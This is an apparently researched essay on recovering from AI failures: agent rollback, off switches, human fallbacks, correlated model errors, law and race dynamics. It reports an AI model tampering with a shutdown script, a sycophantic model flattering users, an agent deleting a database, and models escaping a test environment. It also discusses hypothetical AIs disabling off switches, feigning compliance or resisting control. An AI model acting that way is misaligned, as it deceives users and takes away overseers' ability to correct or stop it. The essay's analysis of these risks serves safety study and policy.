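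Another experiment used files that a colleague had edited after the agent did. When the colleague had changed a different paragraph, restoring the version the agent started from erased the colleague's work in every test. A merge that removed only the agent's edit kept that work. If both had changed the same line, the merge stopped and left the file for a person to resolve.

### How a faithful rollback can go wrong

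Many systems save an agent's progress so that it can resume after a crash. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, found five ways in which such a system can restore exactly what it saved and still leave the agent in an unsafe state. They ran 347 tasks on each of five agent systems (1,735 runs in all) and rolled each run back to a randomly chosen save point. The examples in the table are about an agent that handles a company's payroll.

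| Problem | Example | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| The saved state leaves something out | The agent remembers checking the payroll file, but the file wasn't saved and is now a different version | 67.2% |
| The restored parts come from different moments | The agent's notes are from after a correction, but the file is from before it | 28.2% |
| The outside world has changed | The restored mailing list includes somebody who has left the company | 11.4% |
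| The agent acts differently the second time | It spot-checks different payslips and misses an error it found before | 67.7% |
| The agent forgets an outside effect | It pays everybody's wages again | 2.3% |

Some of the differences counted in the percentages would only make a task fail, so not all of them are security holes. But the researchers chose 30 of the problems to exploit and succeeded every time. The last problem was rare mainly because most tasks used local files or simulated settings. It would probably be more common among agents that spend money.

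Saving more of a computer's state helps with some of these problems. One system saved an entire virtual computer, including its memory, and never had the first two problems. It still had the other three, because a snapshot of a computer doesn't include records held elsewhere, such as a bank's.

Changing the order of the steps doesn't solve the payment problem. If the agent pays and then records the payment, a crash in between can make it pay twice. If it records the payment first, a crash in between can mean that it never pays. Wu and colleagues built 96 workflows involving payments, messages and other outside changes, and interrupted each one between the two steps. Recovery went wrong in 90 of them when the action came first and in 93 when the record came first. Because the tests always placed the crash at the worst moment, these figures don't measure how often such crashes happen.

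A better solution is to give each payment a unique reference, so that the bank rejects a second request with the same reference. Ordinary software can send the same request again. But Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that an AI agent writes a new request, which may differ from the first. It would be safer for a separate program to take the reference from the invoice than for the agent to make one up.

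A rollback may also return an agent to the flawed plan that caused the trouble. Wang and colleagues had an AI model analyse 95 failed runs by groups of agents. Restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of them, but in 56 the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. The faults typically started 18% of the way through a run, so going back to before the fault would usually have meant redoing most of the work.

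### The rarest capability

Researchers have paid much less attention to recovery than to what agents can do. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveyed 435 works about agents that keep memories, permissions or unfinished tasks from one session to the next. Only 27 included any form of rollback, the fewest for any stage in the handling of stored information, while 269 dealt with retrieving it.

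Even the figure of 27 combines three different abilities: restoring the agent's memory, undoing a half-finished task, and undoing an effect on the outside world, such as a payment. Ding and colleagues consider the last ability the most important and the rarest.

Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, found a similar gap in 63 research papers and other public documents. Forty clearly described how agents use tools, but only two clearly described recovery. Companies may have recovery systems that they don't write about, so these counts only show what outsiders can check. A customer choosing an agent has to rely on the same kind of documents.

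### Rolling back a model

Developers can roll back an AI model as well as the data it works on. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic. By OpenAI's account, the new version flattered users, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. The company began restoring the previous version on 28 April and finished about a day later.

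New conversations then went back to roughly how they had been. But OpenAI couldn't take back the advice the model had already given or undo its effects on anyone who had followed it. Existing conversations also still contained the flattering replies. Because a chatbot reads the earlier part of a conversation before it answers, the older model could have picked up some of the newer one's tone. Similarly, a restored payroll agent may work from notes that no longer match its files.

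OpenAI could replace the model for everyone because it ran on the company's own computers and the company had a previous version it was willing to use. A developer can't replace a model for everyone if its weights are open. Rolling back also wouldn't fix a fault that began early in training and was present in every saved version.

The rollback came quickly partly because the fault was easy to see. OpenAI's automatic tests and trials with users had looked good before the release, although some expert testers had felt something was slightly off. A model that gave subtly worse advice on one medical condition might stay in use for months. By then, hospitals might have built their procedures around it, and returning to the old version would cause new problems.

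### Leaks and slow corruption

Restoring a backup doesn't make leaked data private again. A company can replace a leaked password so that the old one no longer works, but it can't replace a patient's medical history. It can tell the patient, pay compensation and ask whoever has the records to delete them. None of this guarantees that every copy is gone, so for confidential data, preventing a leak is much more important than planning a recovery.

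Slow corruption is harder to notice than a missing database. Suppose an agent that updates a warehouse's records starts entering one stock count in 200 incorrectly. Each new backup copies the errors, while the system deletes old backups to make room.

Railway's *Backups* gives a typical schedule, in which the host keeps daily backups for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 and monthly ones for 89. If the warehouse notices the errors after four days, it can restore a clean daily copy. After 60 days it would need a monthly one, and restoring that would also erase two months of correct entries. After 100 days, every remaining backup contains errors.

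A log of the agent's changes would let staff correct the bad changes without losing the good ones, provided they kept the log long enough and the agent couldn't edit it. Staff would also need a way to tell which changes were bad, which in a warehouse may require someone to count the boxes.

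## Shutting a system off and carrying on without it

Restored records are of little use when an organisation's staff have forgotten how to work with them. If an AI has to stay off for a day or a month, the organisation needs a fallback, which is another way of doing the work, by people or by a different system.

A weak fallback can make an off switch almost unusable. Suppose a hospital's AI reads 1,000 scans a day, about 50 of them urgent, and the staff suspect that a fault makes it miss five urgent scans a day. Anyone on duty could switch it off, but if the radiologists can read only 600 scans a day themselves, in the order they arrive, 400 will go unread, including about 20 urgent ones. The hospital does better to leave the AI running. If the radiologists could read 940, only about three urgent scans would go unread, and the hospital should switch the AI off.

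### What an off switch has to stop

A large AI model usually runs as many copies on many machines, so unplugging one computer won't stop it, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* points out. An operator has to find every copy, stop its output and cancel the passwords its agents use to reach other systems. Even then, work that an agent has already handed over may continue. If an agent told a bank on Wednesday to pay 500 invoices on Friday, switching the agent off on Thursday won't stop the payments.

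OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system of the same name that lets the company cut off a research job's output in 35 seconds. That is fast enough for problems that build up over a day or more, as they did before the Hugging Face break-in. It would not have saved PocketOS's database, which an agent deleted in nine seconds. The time people take to decide also adds to the 35 seconds.

OpenAI wants to remove that delay for the most severe problems. In early September the company told two members of Congress that it was building automated shutdown, though people still made the decision at that time, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability*. An automatic switch is faster, but even rare mistakes can cause regular interruptions. If it watched 10,000 jobs a day and wrongly stopped one in 1,000, it would interrupt ten harmless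 jobs daily. A laboratory can restart ten jobs fairly easily, but an air traffic controller couldn't accept ten false alarms a day.

Control Room also stops model output if Control Room itself breaks down. This is a sensible default for research, where a pause mainly causes delay and expense. In the hospital, the same default could let a minor software fault at 3 a.m. leave many scans unread, unless radiologists were ready to take over.

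Salesforce's Agent Kill Switch lets a customer stop one request, one agent or, in an emergency, everything in the customer's account. It also blocks the credentials the agent needs. Axios reported that Anthropic was concentrating on detecting sabotage rather than on automatic shutdown. But Anthropic had already shown in June that it could switch off a public model, when it cut off every Fable 5 customer to comply with a government order.

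An off switch should also be out of the AI's reach, on a separate system with its own passwords. In 2025, the research group Palisade Research had OpenAI's o3 model work on mathematics problems on a computer that also held a script for shutting the model down. In 7 of 100 runs, o3 interfered with the script even though the researchers had instructed it to allow the shutdown. Without that instruction, it did so in 79 of 100 runs. The researchers had made the script easy to tamper with, so the result is little evidence that a model could disable a switch on a separate system.

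None of these switches can stop a copy running on somebody else's computers. A 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, would build the control into advanced AI chips, so that they ran only with a valid licence. Withholding the licence would stop an AI wherever it was running. But this would work only if all the countries with access to such chips required the licensing, and the mechanism would have to resist tampering by a capable AI.

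### Systems that fail together

The obvious fallback for an AI is a second AI. Engineers call this redundancy, having more than one way to do the same job. As with layers of containment, it helps most if the systems fail independently. If two independent systems are each down on 1% of days, the chance that both are down on a given day is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, which works out to about one day in 27 years.

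Now suppose that a tenth of each system's failures have a shared cause, such as a power cut that stops both. The shared cause strikes with probability 0.001, and each system fails separately with probability 0.009. The chance that both are down is then about:

0.001 + (0.009 × 0.009) = 0.00108

This is about 11 times the figure for independent failures. It would happen roughly every two and a half years.

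| Share of failures with a common cause | Chance that both are down on a given day | Average time between such days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0001 | 27 years |
| 1% | 0.0002 | 14 years |
| 10% | 0.0011 | 2.5 years |
| 50% | 0.0050 | 6.5 months |
| All | 0.0100 | 100 days |

Nearly all the risk in the 10% row comes from the shared cause. If the engineers eliminated the separate failures, the risk would fall only from 0.0011 to 0.0010. They would do better to give the second system its own power supply.

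The Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011 followed this pattern. An earthquake cut off the plant's outside electricity, and the resulting tsunami flooded most of the emergency generators. The generators were a good backup against a fallen power line, but they stood where the same earthquake could disable them.

Programs can fail together from a common cause that is harder to see than a flood. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two American universities, working separately, write 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million inputs.

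Most of the programs gave the right answer more than 99.9% of the time. However, two or more of them failed on the same input 1,255 times, roughly ten times as often as expected if their failures were independent. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes such overlap to shared readings of ambiguous specifications, common design strategies and similar reasoning. Having programmers work separately does little to prevent these problems.

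A second version can still be useful, although the experiment is sometimes taken to show that it is pointless. A later study by the software researcher Les Hatton found that several versions could improve reliability in practice, according to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). In the table above, two systems that share a tenth of their failures are together about nine times as reliable as one.

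Language models probably have more in common with each other than Knight and Leveson's students did, since they learn from much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer. Two models choosing randomly among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

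These figures don't show how often a second model would fail when the first one does. They matter most when one model checks another's work. If a bank investigates a loan decision only when its two models disagree, it will miss the cases where both make the same mistake.

More accurate models also tended to make more similar errors, so the two best models on the market may work poorly as a main model and its backup. Suppose the main model fails 1% of the time. If an equally good backup shares half of those failures, both will be wrong about 0.5% of the time. A cruder program that fails 5% of the time for unrelated reasons would be a better backup, because both would be wrong only 0.05% of the time (0.01 × 0.05).

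Two models can also have the same supplier. An organisation that kept Claude Mythos 5 as its backup for Fable 5 would have lost both on 12 June, because the two shared an underlying model and the same company had to switch both off.

### People as the fallback

People are a valuable fallback because they fail for different reasons than software does. Nurses, for example, can keep working when a bad update disables an AI system. But people may lose skills that they rarely use, and staff who join after the AI is introduced may never learn them.

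Some evidence of this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and co-authors studied four Polish centres that began using an AI at the end of 2021 to point out possible growths. After that, whether a doctor had the AI's help depended on the date of the examination. They compared how often doctors working without the AI found adenomas in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after.

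| Examinations | Number | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, with the AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with the AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Working without AI, the doctors found adenomas in six fewer patients per hundred than before. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.6 to 10.5 fewer, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop.

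Loss of skill is only one possible explanation, though. The researchers didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI, and the patients in the two periods may have differed. The centres also did about three-quarters more examinations in the second period, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. Detection was lower than before even with the AI on, which suggests something besides the doctors' skill had changed. The study covered 19 experienced doctors, and it can't show how trainees would fare or whether a few weeks of practice would restore the old rate.

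Pilots have relied on automation for much longer. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and co-authors tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' skills at reading the instruments and flying by hand were rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. A hospital that wants a reliable fallback should therefore practise decisions as well as routine tasks. A radiologist may remember how to read a scan but be out of practice at deciding which of 400 to read first.

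If an AI doubles an office's output, working without it one day in 20 for practice reduces total output by only 2.5%. The office would learn how much work it can do by hand, who has the authority to switch the AI off and which forms no longer exist on paper. It should hold some of these drills without warning, because staff who know the date can finish pending work beforehand.

A fallback doesn't have to do everything the AI did. The hospital could ask referring doctors to mark urgent cases on the request, so the radiologists could read those first. This wouldn't catch the emergencies that only the scan reveals, but it would make a shutdown much safer. An insurer could pay existing claims by hand and stop selling new policies for a week.

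Spare staff are the hardest fallback to maintain. A firm that has replaced 40 clerks with an AI saves their wages. Keeping ten of them to handle urgent cases gives up a quarter of that saving, and this will look like waste in a year without a failure.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has rules on stopping high-risk systems and on backups for them, though the rules won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can, as appropriate and proportionate, interrupt them with a "stop" button or something similar. The system must then halt "in a safe state", which rules out, for example, a machine stopping halfway through an injection.

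The wording on backups is weaker. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of robustness and allows providers to achieve it through "technical redundancy solutions, which may include backup or fail-safe plans". A backup is therefore permitted but not required. An organisation that uses a high-risk system must assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority to oversee it. But somebody can be competent to supervise an AI without being able to do its work, and the Act doesn't require a hospital to keep enough radiologists to manage without the AI. Some industries have stricter rules. Banks in the EU, for example, must plan how they would leave a supplier of critical computer services.

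Regulators can also force a shutdown. Constantin reports that since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model from the EU market. A recall should work well for a model that runs on its developer's own computers, but not for one with open weights.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would require large developers to be able to stop a model's output, cut off users and shut the model down. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems whose training used more than $100 million of computing. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after certain incidents, including unintended conduct by an AI that killed ten people or caused $100 million in damage. Ignoring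 the order could cost $20 million a day, and an appeal to the Secretary would not suspend it.

Because a sudden shutdown can do harm, the bill would require the Secretary to consider measures short of one, such as slowing the model down, disabling one ability, or moving the work that depends on it to a backup system or an earlier version. The Secretary would also have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure. These provisions are sensible, but a developer can't supply most of the fallback, such as trained engineers at a water company, even though it can restore last year's model within hours.

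TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a shutdown order could put a customer's business at risk unless the customer had another model ready. Fable 5's customers had already learned this in June, although nothing had gone wrong with their own systems. A fallback is therefore useful even to a firm that is sure its AI will never misbehave.

The bill's definitions may also be too narrow. Its sponsors cited the Hugging Face incident, but the bill excludes events during "structured testing", and OpenAI was testing its models when they broke out. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion ended when the models left the test environment, but it would be easier to write that into the bill than to argue about it in an emergency.

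### Emergencies that reach beyond one organisation

A hospital can plan for the loss of its own AI, but it can't do much about an AI that nobody controls and that runs on computers in several countries. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report from the research institute RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) examined how ready governments and developers were for such an event. They found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response, and no agreement on which warning signs matter most.

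Without a clear threshold for shutting an AI off, responders can lose the hours when acting would help most. If an AI spreads to twice as many machines every six hours, it will be on 16 times as many after a day spent deciding whether to act. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it. They recommend that developers prepare fast and flexible measures, agree on who alerts whom, and hold regular exercises. They also recommend that governments consider making incident reporting mandatory.

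*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes how people might respond to a loss of control. It first separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible, then divides the costly ones into accidents and deliberate resistance by an AI. An accident might involve trading programs that react to one another faster than people can follow. A circuit breaker could stop them automatically, like the ones stock exchanges already use when prices plunge, and the exchange can reopen once the market has calmed down. An AI that resists control might only appear to have stopped resisting, so people should keep each restriction in place until they have checked that the threat is gone.

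| Class of response | Accident | AI that resists control |
|---|---|---|
| 0: at most one data centre | Automatic off switches | Isolating the system |
| 1: serious limits on infrastructure | Emergency shutdown of AI across several industries | Closing networks and cutting off computing power |
| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Coordinated shutdowns in several countries | Cutting off electricity and production |

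Class 2 measures could themselves be catastrophic. Gruetzemacher expects they would disrupt medicine, food and water for billions of people, and suggests using a measure only when the incident would do damage at least comparable to that caused by the measure.

Under that rule, better preparation allows earlier action. Suppose a government thinks an incident has a 10% chance of causing £300 billion of damage, an expected loss of £30 billion. It should wait if closing the country's data centres would cost £50 billion, but close them at once if preparation had cut that cost to £20 billion by letting hospitals, shops and power companies manage without them. Gruetzemacher therefore prioritises food supplies, medicines and spare power capacity, which would also help in a flood or a war.

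The more exotic options look worse. Gruetzemacher describes a 2025 RAND analysis by Michael Vermeer of three technical ways to stop a rogue AI worldwide. One is to shut down the whole internet, which Vermeer considers particularly difficult. Another is a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics over a huge area, including those that keep people alive. The third is to release other AI programs to hunt down the rogue AI or compete with it for computing power. Nobody has built such a program for this purpose. Releasing one might leave people with two AI systems to get back under control, since Gruetzemacher notes that a program sent to hunt the rogue AI would probably have to be as unconstrained as its target.

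If copies of an AI survive a shutdown, reconnecting the networks could start the incident again. A government might have to replace equipment or leave some networks off for months. How long it can leave them off depends on how long people can manage without them.

### Failures that nobody can repair

The most serious objection to relying on recovery is that a backup is useless if nobody survives to restore it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence with the wrong aims would kill everyone. People usually make a technology safe by learning from its failures, but they could not learn from a failure that killed them all.

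Gruetzemacher points out that recovery could also be impossible in a future where people survive but have permanently lost any say in what happens. The backup tapes in the vault might be in perfect condition, but the AI might not let anyone use them.

A common reply is that most failures fall far short of this, which has been true so far. In every case in this account, from the lost coursework to the break-in at Hugging Face, people could repair at least some of the damage. Backups and fallbacks are worth having for these failures alone, even though they won't help in the most extreme ones.

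But counting failures is a poor way to compare them. Suppose that 999 out of 1,000 serious failures would each kill ten people without a fallback, and the last would kill all eight billion with or without one. Perfect fallbacks would save 9,990 lives but barely reduce the expected number of deaths. The reply therefore justifies spending money on recovery, but not building a system that might cause the last kind of failure. Good backups could even do harm if they made developers more willing to take that risk.

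A better reply is that preparation can affect whether a failure becomes impossible to repair. Gruetzemacher suggests moving cases from "impossible" to "extremely costly" by, for example, keeping a physical way to shut down power stations that no software can override, and building robots that stop working unless people regularly renew their authorisation. A country that can run for a month without AI can switch it off on a strong suspicion. Otherwise it may have to wait for proof, and by then the AI may control more of what people need to stop it.

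This reply assumes that physical and mathematical barriers would hold against a superintelligence, which nobody can test in advance. Gruetzemacher expects strong defences to deter an AI from attempting a takeover, but acknowledges that an AI might take significant risks if it expected people to replace it soon. An early shutdown also requires some sign of trouble. An AI that behaved perfectly until it was strong enough to win would give people no reason to shut it off, even if they could manage well without it.

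## Whether the safer designs will be chosen

Off switches, narrow models, guardrails and closed environments protect people only if somebody builds them. Each takes time or money or makes the system less useful, and a developer can usually decide to do without them. Some people argue that developers will choose safety anyway, because nobody wants a dangerous machine. The best-known defenders of this view include the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who worked on AI at Facebook.

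In a 2019 online exchange, reproduced in the forum post *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, LeCun argued that people will choose the safer designs. He wrote that cars without brakes would kill people, but nobody is stupid enough to leave the brakes out. Pinker made a similar point to the computer scientist Stuart Russell in the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat* (2020). He thought engineers need no warning against giving an untested AI one vague goal and control of the world's infrastructure, because doing so is obviously foolish.

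Their case needs four premises:

1. An AI is dangerous only if somebody gives it dangerous features.
2. Designers can recognise those features.
3. Designers will leave them out.
4. Nobody else will add them.

### Danger that nobody put in

Pinker supports the first premise by separating intelligence from the wish to dominate. He argues that the two go together in people because evolution favored those who won contests for food and mates, but that machines have no such history. He gives the example of his phone, which doesn't resist when he drops it in the toilet. LeCun went further and wrote that existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such".

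Russell replied with the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Suppose there is a 5% chance that somebody will switch it off on the way, and it can press a button that disables that person. It delivers the coffee 95% of the time if it leaves the button alone, and every time if it presses it. Because delivering the coffee is its only goal, the robot will press the button, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct. It would do the same if the chance of being switched off were one in a million.

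LeCun's answer was to add safeguards to the goal. That is easy in this example, since the robot will leave the button alone if the penalty for pressing it is more than 5% of the value of the coffee. But it might lock the kitchen door instead. Tony Zador, who had written an article with LeCun, suggested that a very powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch rather than hurt anyone. Russell pointed out that people are trying to avoid robots that nobody can switch off.

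Russell argues more broadly that any list of goals leaves something out, and that a powerful AI will tend to push whatever is missing to an extreme if that helps it achieve the listed goals. His example is the colour of the sky, which nobody would think to list, though many people would be upset if an AI turned it orange with pink stripes.

The first premise is therefore wrong as it stands, because designers can make an AI unsafe just by leaving something out. In Palisade Research's tests, OpenAI's o3 model often interfered with the shutdown script, although nobody had told it to stay on. LeCun's argument still holds in a weaker form, in which developers have to add safeguards deliberately but will do so, as car makers do with brakes.

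Experts disagree about how much of this applies to real systems. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with a background in AI and found that their views fell into two clusters, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. Of all respondents, 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without their own goals, and 35% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. But 51% expected sufficiently advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control on their own.

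People in the "tool" cluster knew less about safety research. Across the survey, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea, illustrated by the coffee robot, that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to survive and gather resources. Explaining the idea better might change some minds, as Field suggests, but the link could also arise because people who are already worried have more reason to read about it. Only 10% of those invited replied, so the percentages may not be representative.

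### Recognising a fault in time

Pinker expects engineers to find dangerous features by testing. Russell gave the example of Intel, which tested its Pentium chip on billions of calculations and still missed a fault that made some answers wrong. An AI that acts in the world is harder to test than a chip, because the results also depend on how people respond to it.

Russell's best example came from LeCun's own employer, Facebook, which had once chosen what to show people by how likely they were to click on it. LeCun said the company had stopped doing this years ago. Russell asked why, and LeCun answered that it had been the wrong objective. A capable company had therefore put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people.

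LeCun could reply that Facebook did notice and change the goal. He expects mistakes with any new technology, and points out that early jetliners lost their wings. This defence is reasonable when people can repair the damage, but it implies that designers may recognise a dangerous feature only after releasing it.

Epic, an American software company, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which usually meant the doctor suspected an infection.

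### Markets and regulators

The sepsis example comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They are nevertheless fairly optimistic, and their defence of the third premise is stronger than Pinker's because it doesn't depend on designers having good sense. They argue that an AI has to succeed at small jobs before people trust it with large ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them from the shop, its owner would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

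The main evidence offered that safer designs will be chosen comes from self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and became the leader. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Tesla has also been aggressive, and in 2025 it was too early to say how much that would harm the company.

Where markets fail, Narayanan and Kapoor expect regulation to work as it has before. Steamboat operators, mine owners and meatpackers once competed by neglecting safety, because much of the harm fell on passengers and workers. This ended when regulation made the companies pay for that harm.

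The essay also describes exceptions. When a car hits somebody, people know which company to blame, but it is much harder to show that a social media feed has made a teenager depressed. Social media companies have therefore had less reason to be careful, and regulators have been slow to act. A company might also be so large that its failure does enormous damage before customers can leave. The essay doesn't cover military AI.

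A more serious gap is that customers can reject only the AI systems they are offered. The models that broke into Hugging Face did so during an internal test, before any customer could reject them. The paperclip argument also works less well for an AI that behaves well on small jobs because it expects to get larger ones. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, and note that developers can catch it by looking inside a model and by using other AIs.

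The recent growth of agents partly fits their view. Companies released many more agents in 2025 and gave them more autonomy, but doubts about reliability and security have slowed adoption. The market is penalising mistakes rather than autonomy. If an agent becomes reliable enough to work unsupervised, customers will probably prefer it to one that keeps asking for approval, as Gwern predicted. A very capable agent with a hidden flaw might sell extremely well, even though the paperclip thief would not.

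### When one careless developer is enough

The fourth premise is about everybody else. If ten developers each choose the safe design with probability 0.9, and they decide independently, the chance that all ten do so is:

0.9¹⁰ = 0.35

So there is a 65% chance that at least one of the ten doesn't choose the safe design. For a 95% chance that all ten do, each would have to choose it about 99.5% of the time.

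*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) connects this with the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious member of a group decides what happens to everyone. It cites a 2020 count of 72 projects in 37 countries that aimed to build artificial general intelligence, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Even if each project had a 99% chance of being careful, the chance that all 72 were careful would be only 48%.

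But most of those projects could never have afforded a leading model, so a smaller number of developers is more realistic for the most dangerous systems. If each of three developers has a 90% chance of choosing a safe design, the chance that all three do is 73%. Their choices also aren't independent, since a new law or a frightening accident could make all three more careful, and rivalry could make them all less careful. Most unsafe designs wouldn't cause a catastrophe either.

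Yoshua Bengio raised this problem in the 2019 exchange, asking how anyone could guarantee that no single person would release a dangerous AI out of stupidity or greed. LeCun answered that a second AI, built only to stop the first, would always win if it had similar computing power, because specialists beat generalists. That might work against a small group with a few rented machines. It is less convincing if the careless developer is one of the largest, since the defenders might not have as much computing power or be ready in time. The defensive AI could also have badly chosen goals.

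### A model of the race

Competition can make a developer careless even if it would prefer to be careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a race between *n* teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so taking precautions lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

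Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. If *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. All the teams choose the same safety level, so each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε then faces two effects:

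- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more than letting a rival win, so the team gains ε*se*/μ.
- If it wins, a disaster is more likely by ε. It wins 1/*n* of the time, so this costs it ε/*n*.

Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

*se*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*en*)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. The table uses the model's formulas with μ = 1 and includes versions in which teams know more about each other.

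| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk if nobody knows any team's skill | If each team knows its own skill | If every team knows every team's skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In this model, disaster becomes more likely with more teams, more enmity between them and, surprisingly, more information about their skill. When teams know each other's skill, a leader with a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead. When a team knows only its own skill, a weak team takes more risks to make up for its weakness. A higher μ makes disaster less likely, because skill then matters more, relative to precautions, in deciding who wins. If μ were 2 and nobody knew any team's skill, two bitter rivals would choose complete safety.

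The model assumes that precautions always slow a team down and that nobody punishes carelessness. Waymo's success is a counterexample to both. But the model explains how sensible people could knowingly build something unsafe, which Pinker and LeCun find hard to imagine.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment that supports part of this account. More than 300 people played a race in pairs. In each round, a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. Unsafe moves brought a larger immediate payoff but raised the player's own chance of a setback after winning or drawing, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

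Players chose unsafe moves about as often when the maximum was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. They were more likely to make an unsafe move after their opponent had, and there was weaker evidence that falling behind had the same effect. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original hypotheses failed, so somebody should repeat the experiment. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI developer puts other people at risk.

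### How large a penalty has to be

A penalty can change whether developers choose to be careful or to race. In this example, two developers, A and B, each face that choice. The figures are invented profits in billions of pounds, with A's listed first.

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| A races | 8, 1 | 4, 4 |

Whatever B does, A earns more by racing (8 instead of 6 if B is careful, 4 instead of 1 if B races). The same is true for B, so both race and earn 4, although both would earn 6 if they were careful. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

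Suppose a regulator fines any developer that races. If B is careful, a fine above £2 billion is enough to keep A careful, because 8 − 2 = 6. If B races, the fine has to be above £3 billion, because 4 − 3 = 1. With a fine of £2.5 billion, each developer will be careful only if it expects the other to be. With a fine above £3 billion, each will be careful whatever the other does.

These figures apply if the regulator catches every racer. If it catches only one in four, the fine has to be above £12 billion to have the same effect. Better inspections can therefore replace larger fines.

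Customers can also punish careless developers. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a developer that ignores safety and may be found out, losing its whole benefit from the market. If A faced that risk in this example, a chance of discovery above 25% would keep it careful while B was careful, but the chance would have to be above 75% if B was racing. The threat of losing customers may therefore be enough to keep a careful industry careful but too weak to end a race that has already started.

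Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, dispute that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma. They argue that supporters of racing overestimate its benefits, and that racing raises the risk of catastrophe and makes rivals more likely to race. If the risk reduced the value of racing alone from 8 to 5, and of racing together from 4 to 0, both developers would do better to be careful, even without a fine.

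However, developers who recognise a danger may not leave it out of their designs. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have all mentioned chances of an AI catastrophe of about 10–25%, and all have kept building AI. They may believe that somebody less careful would build it anyway.

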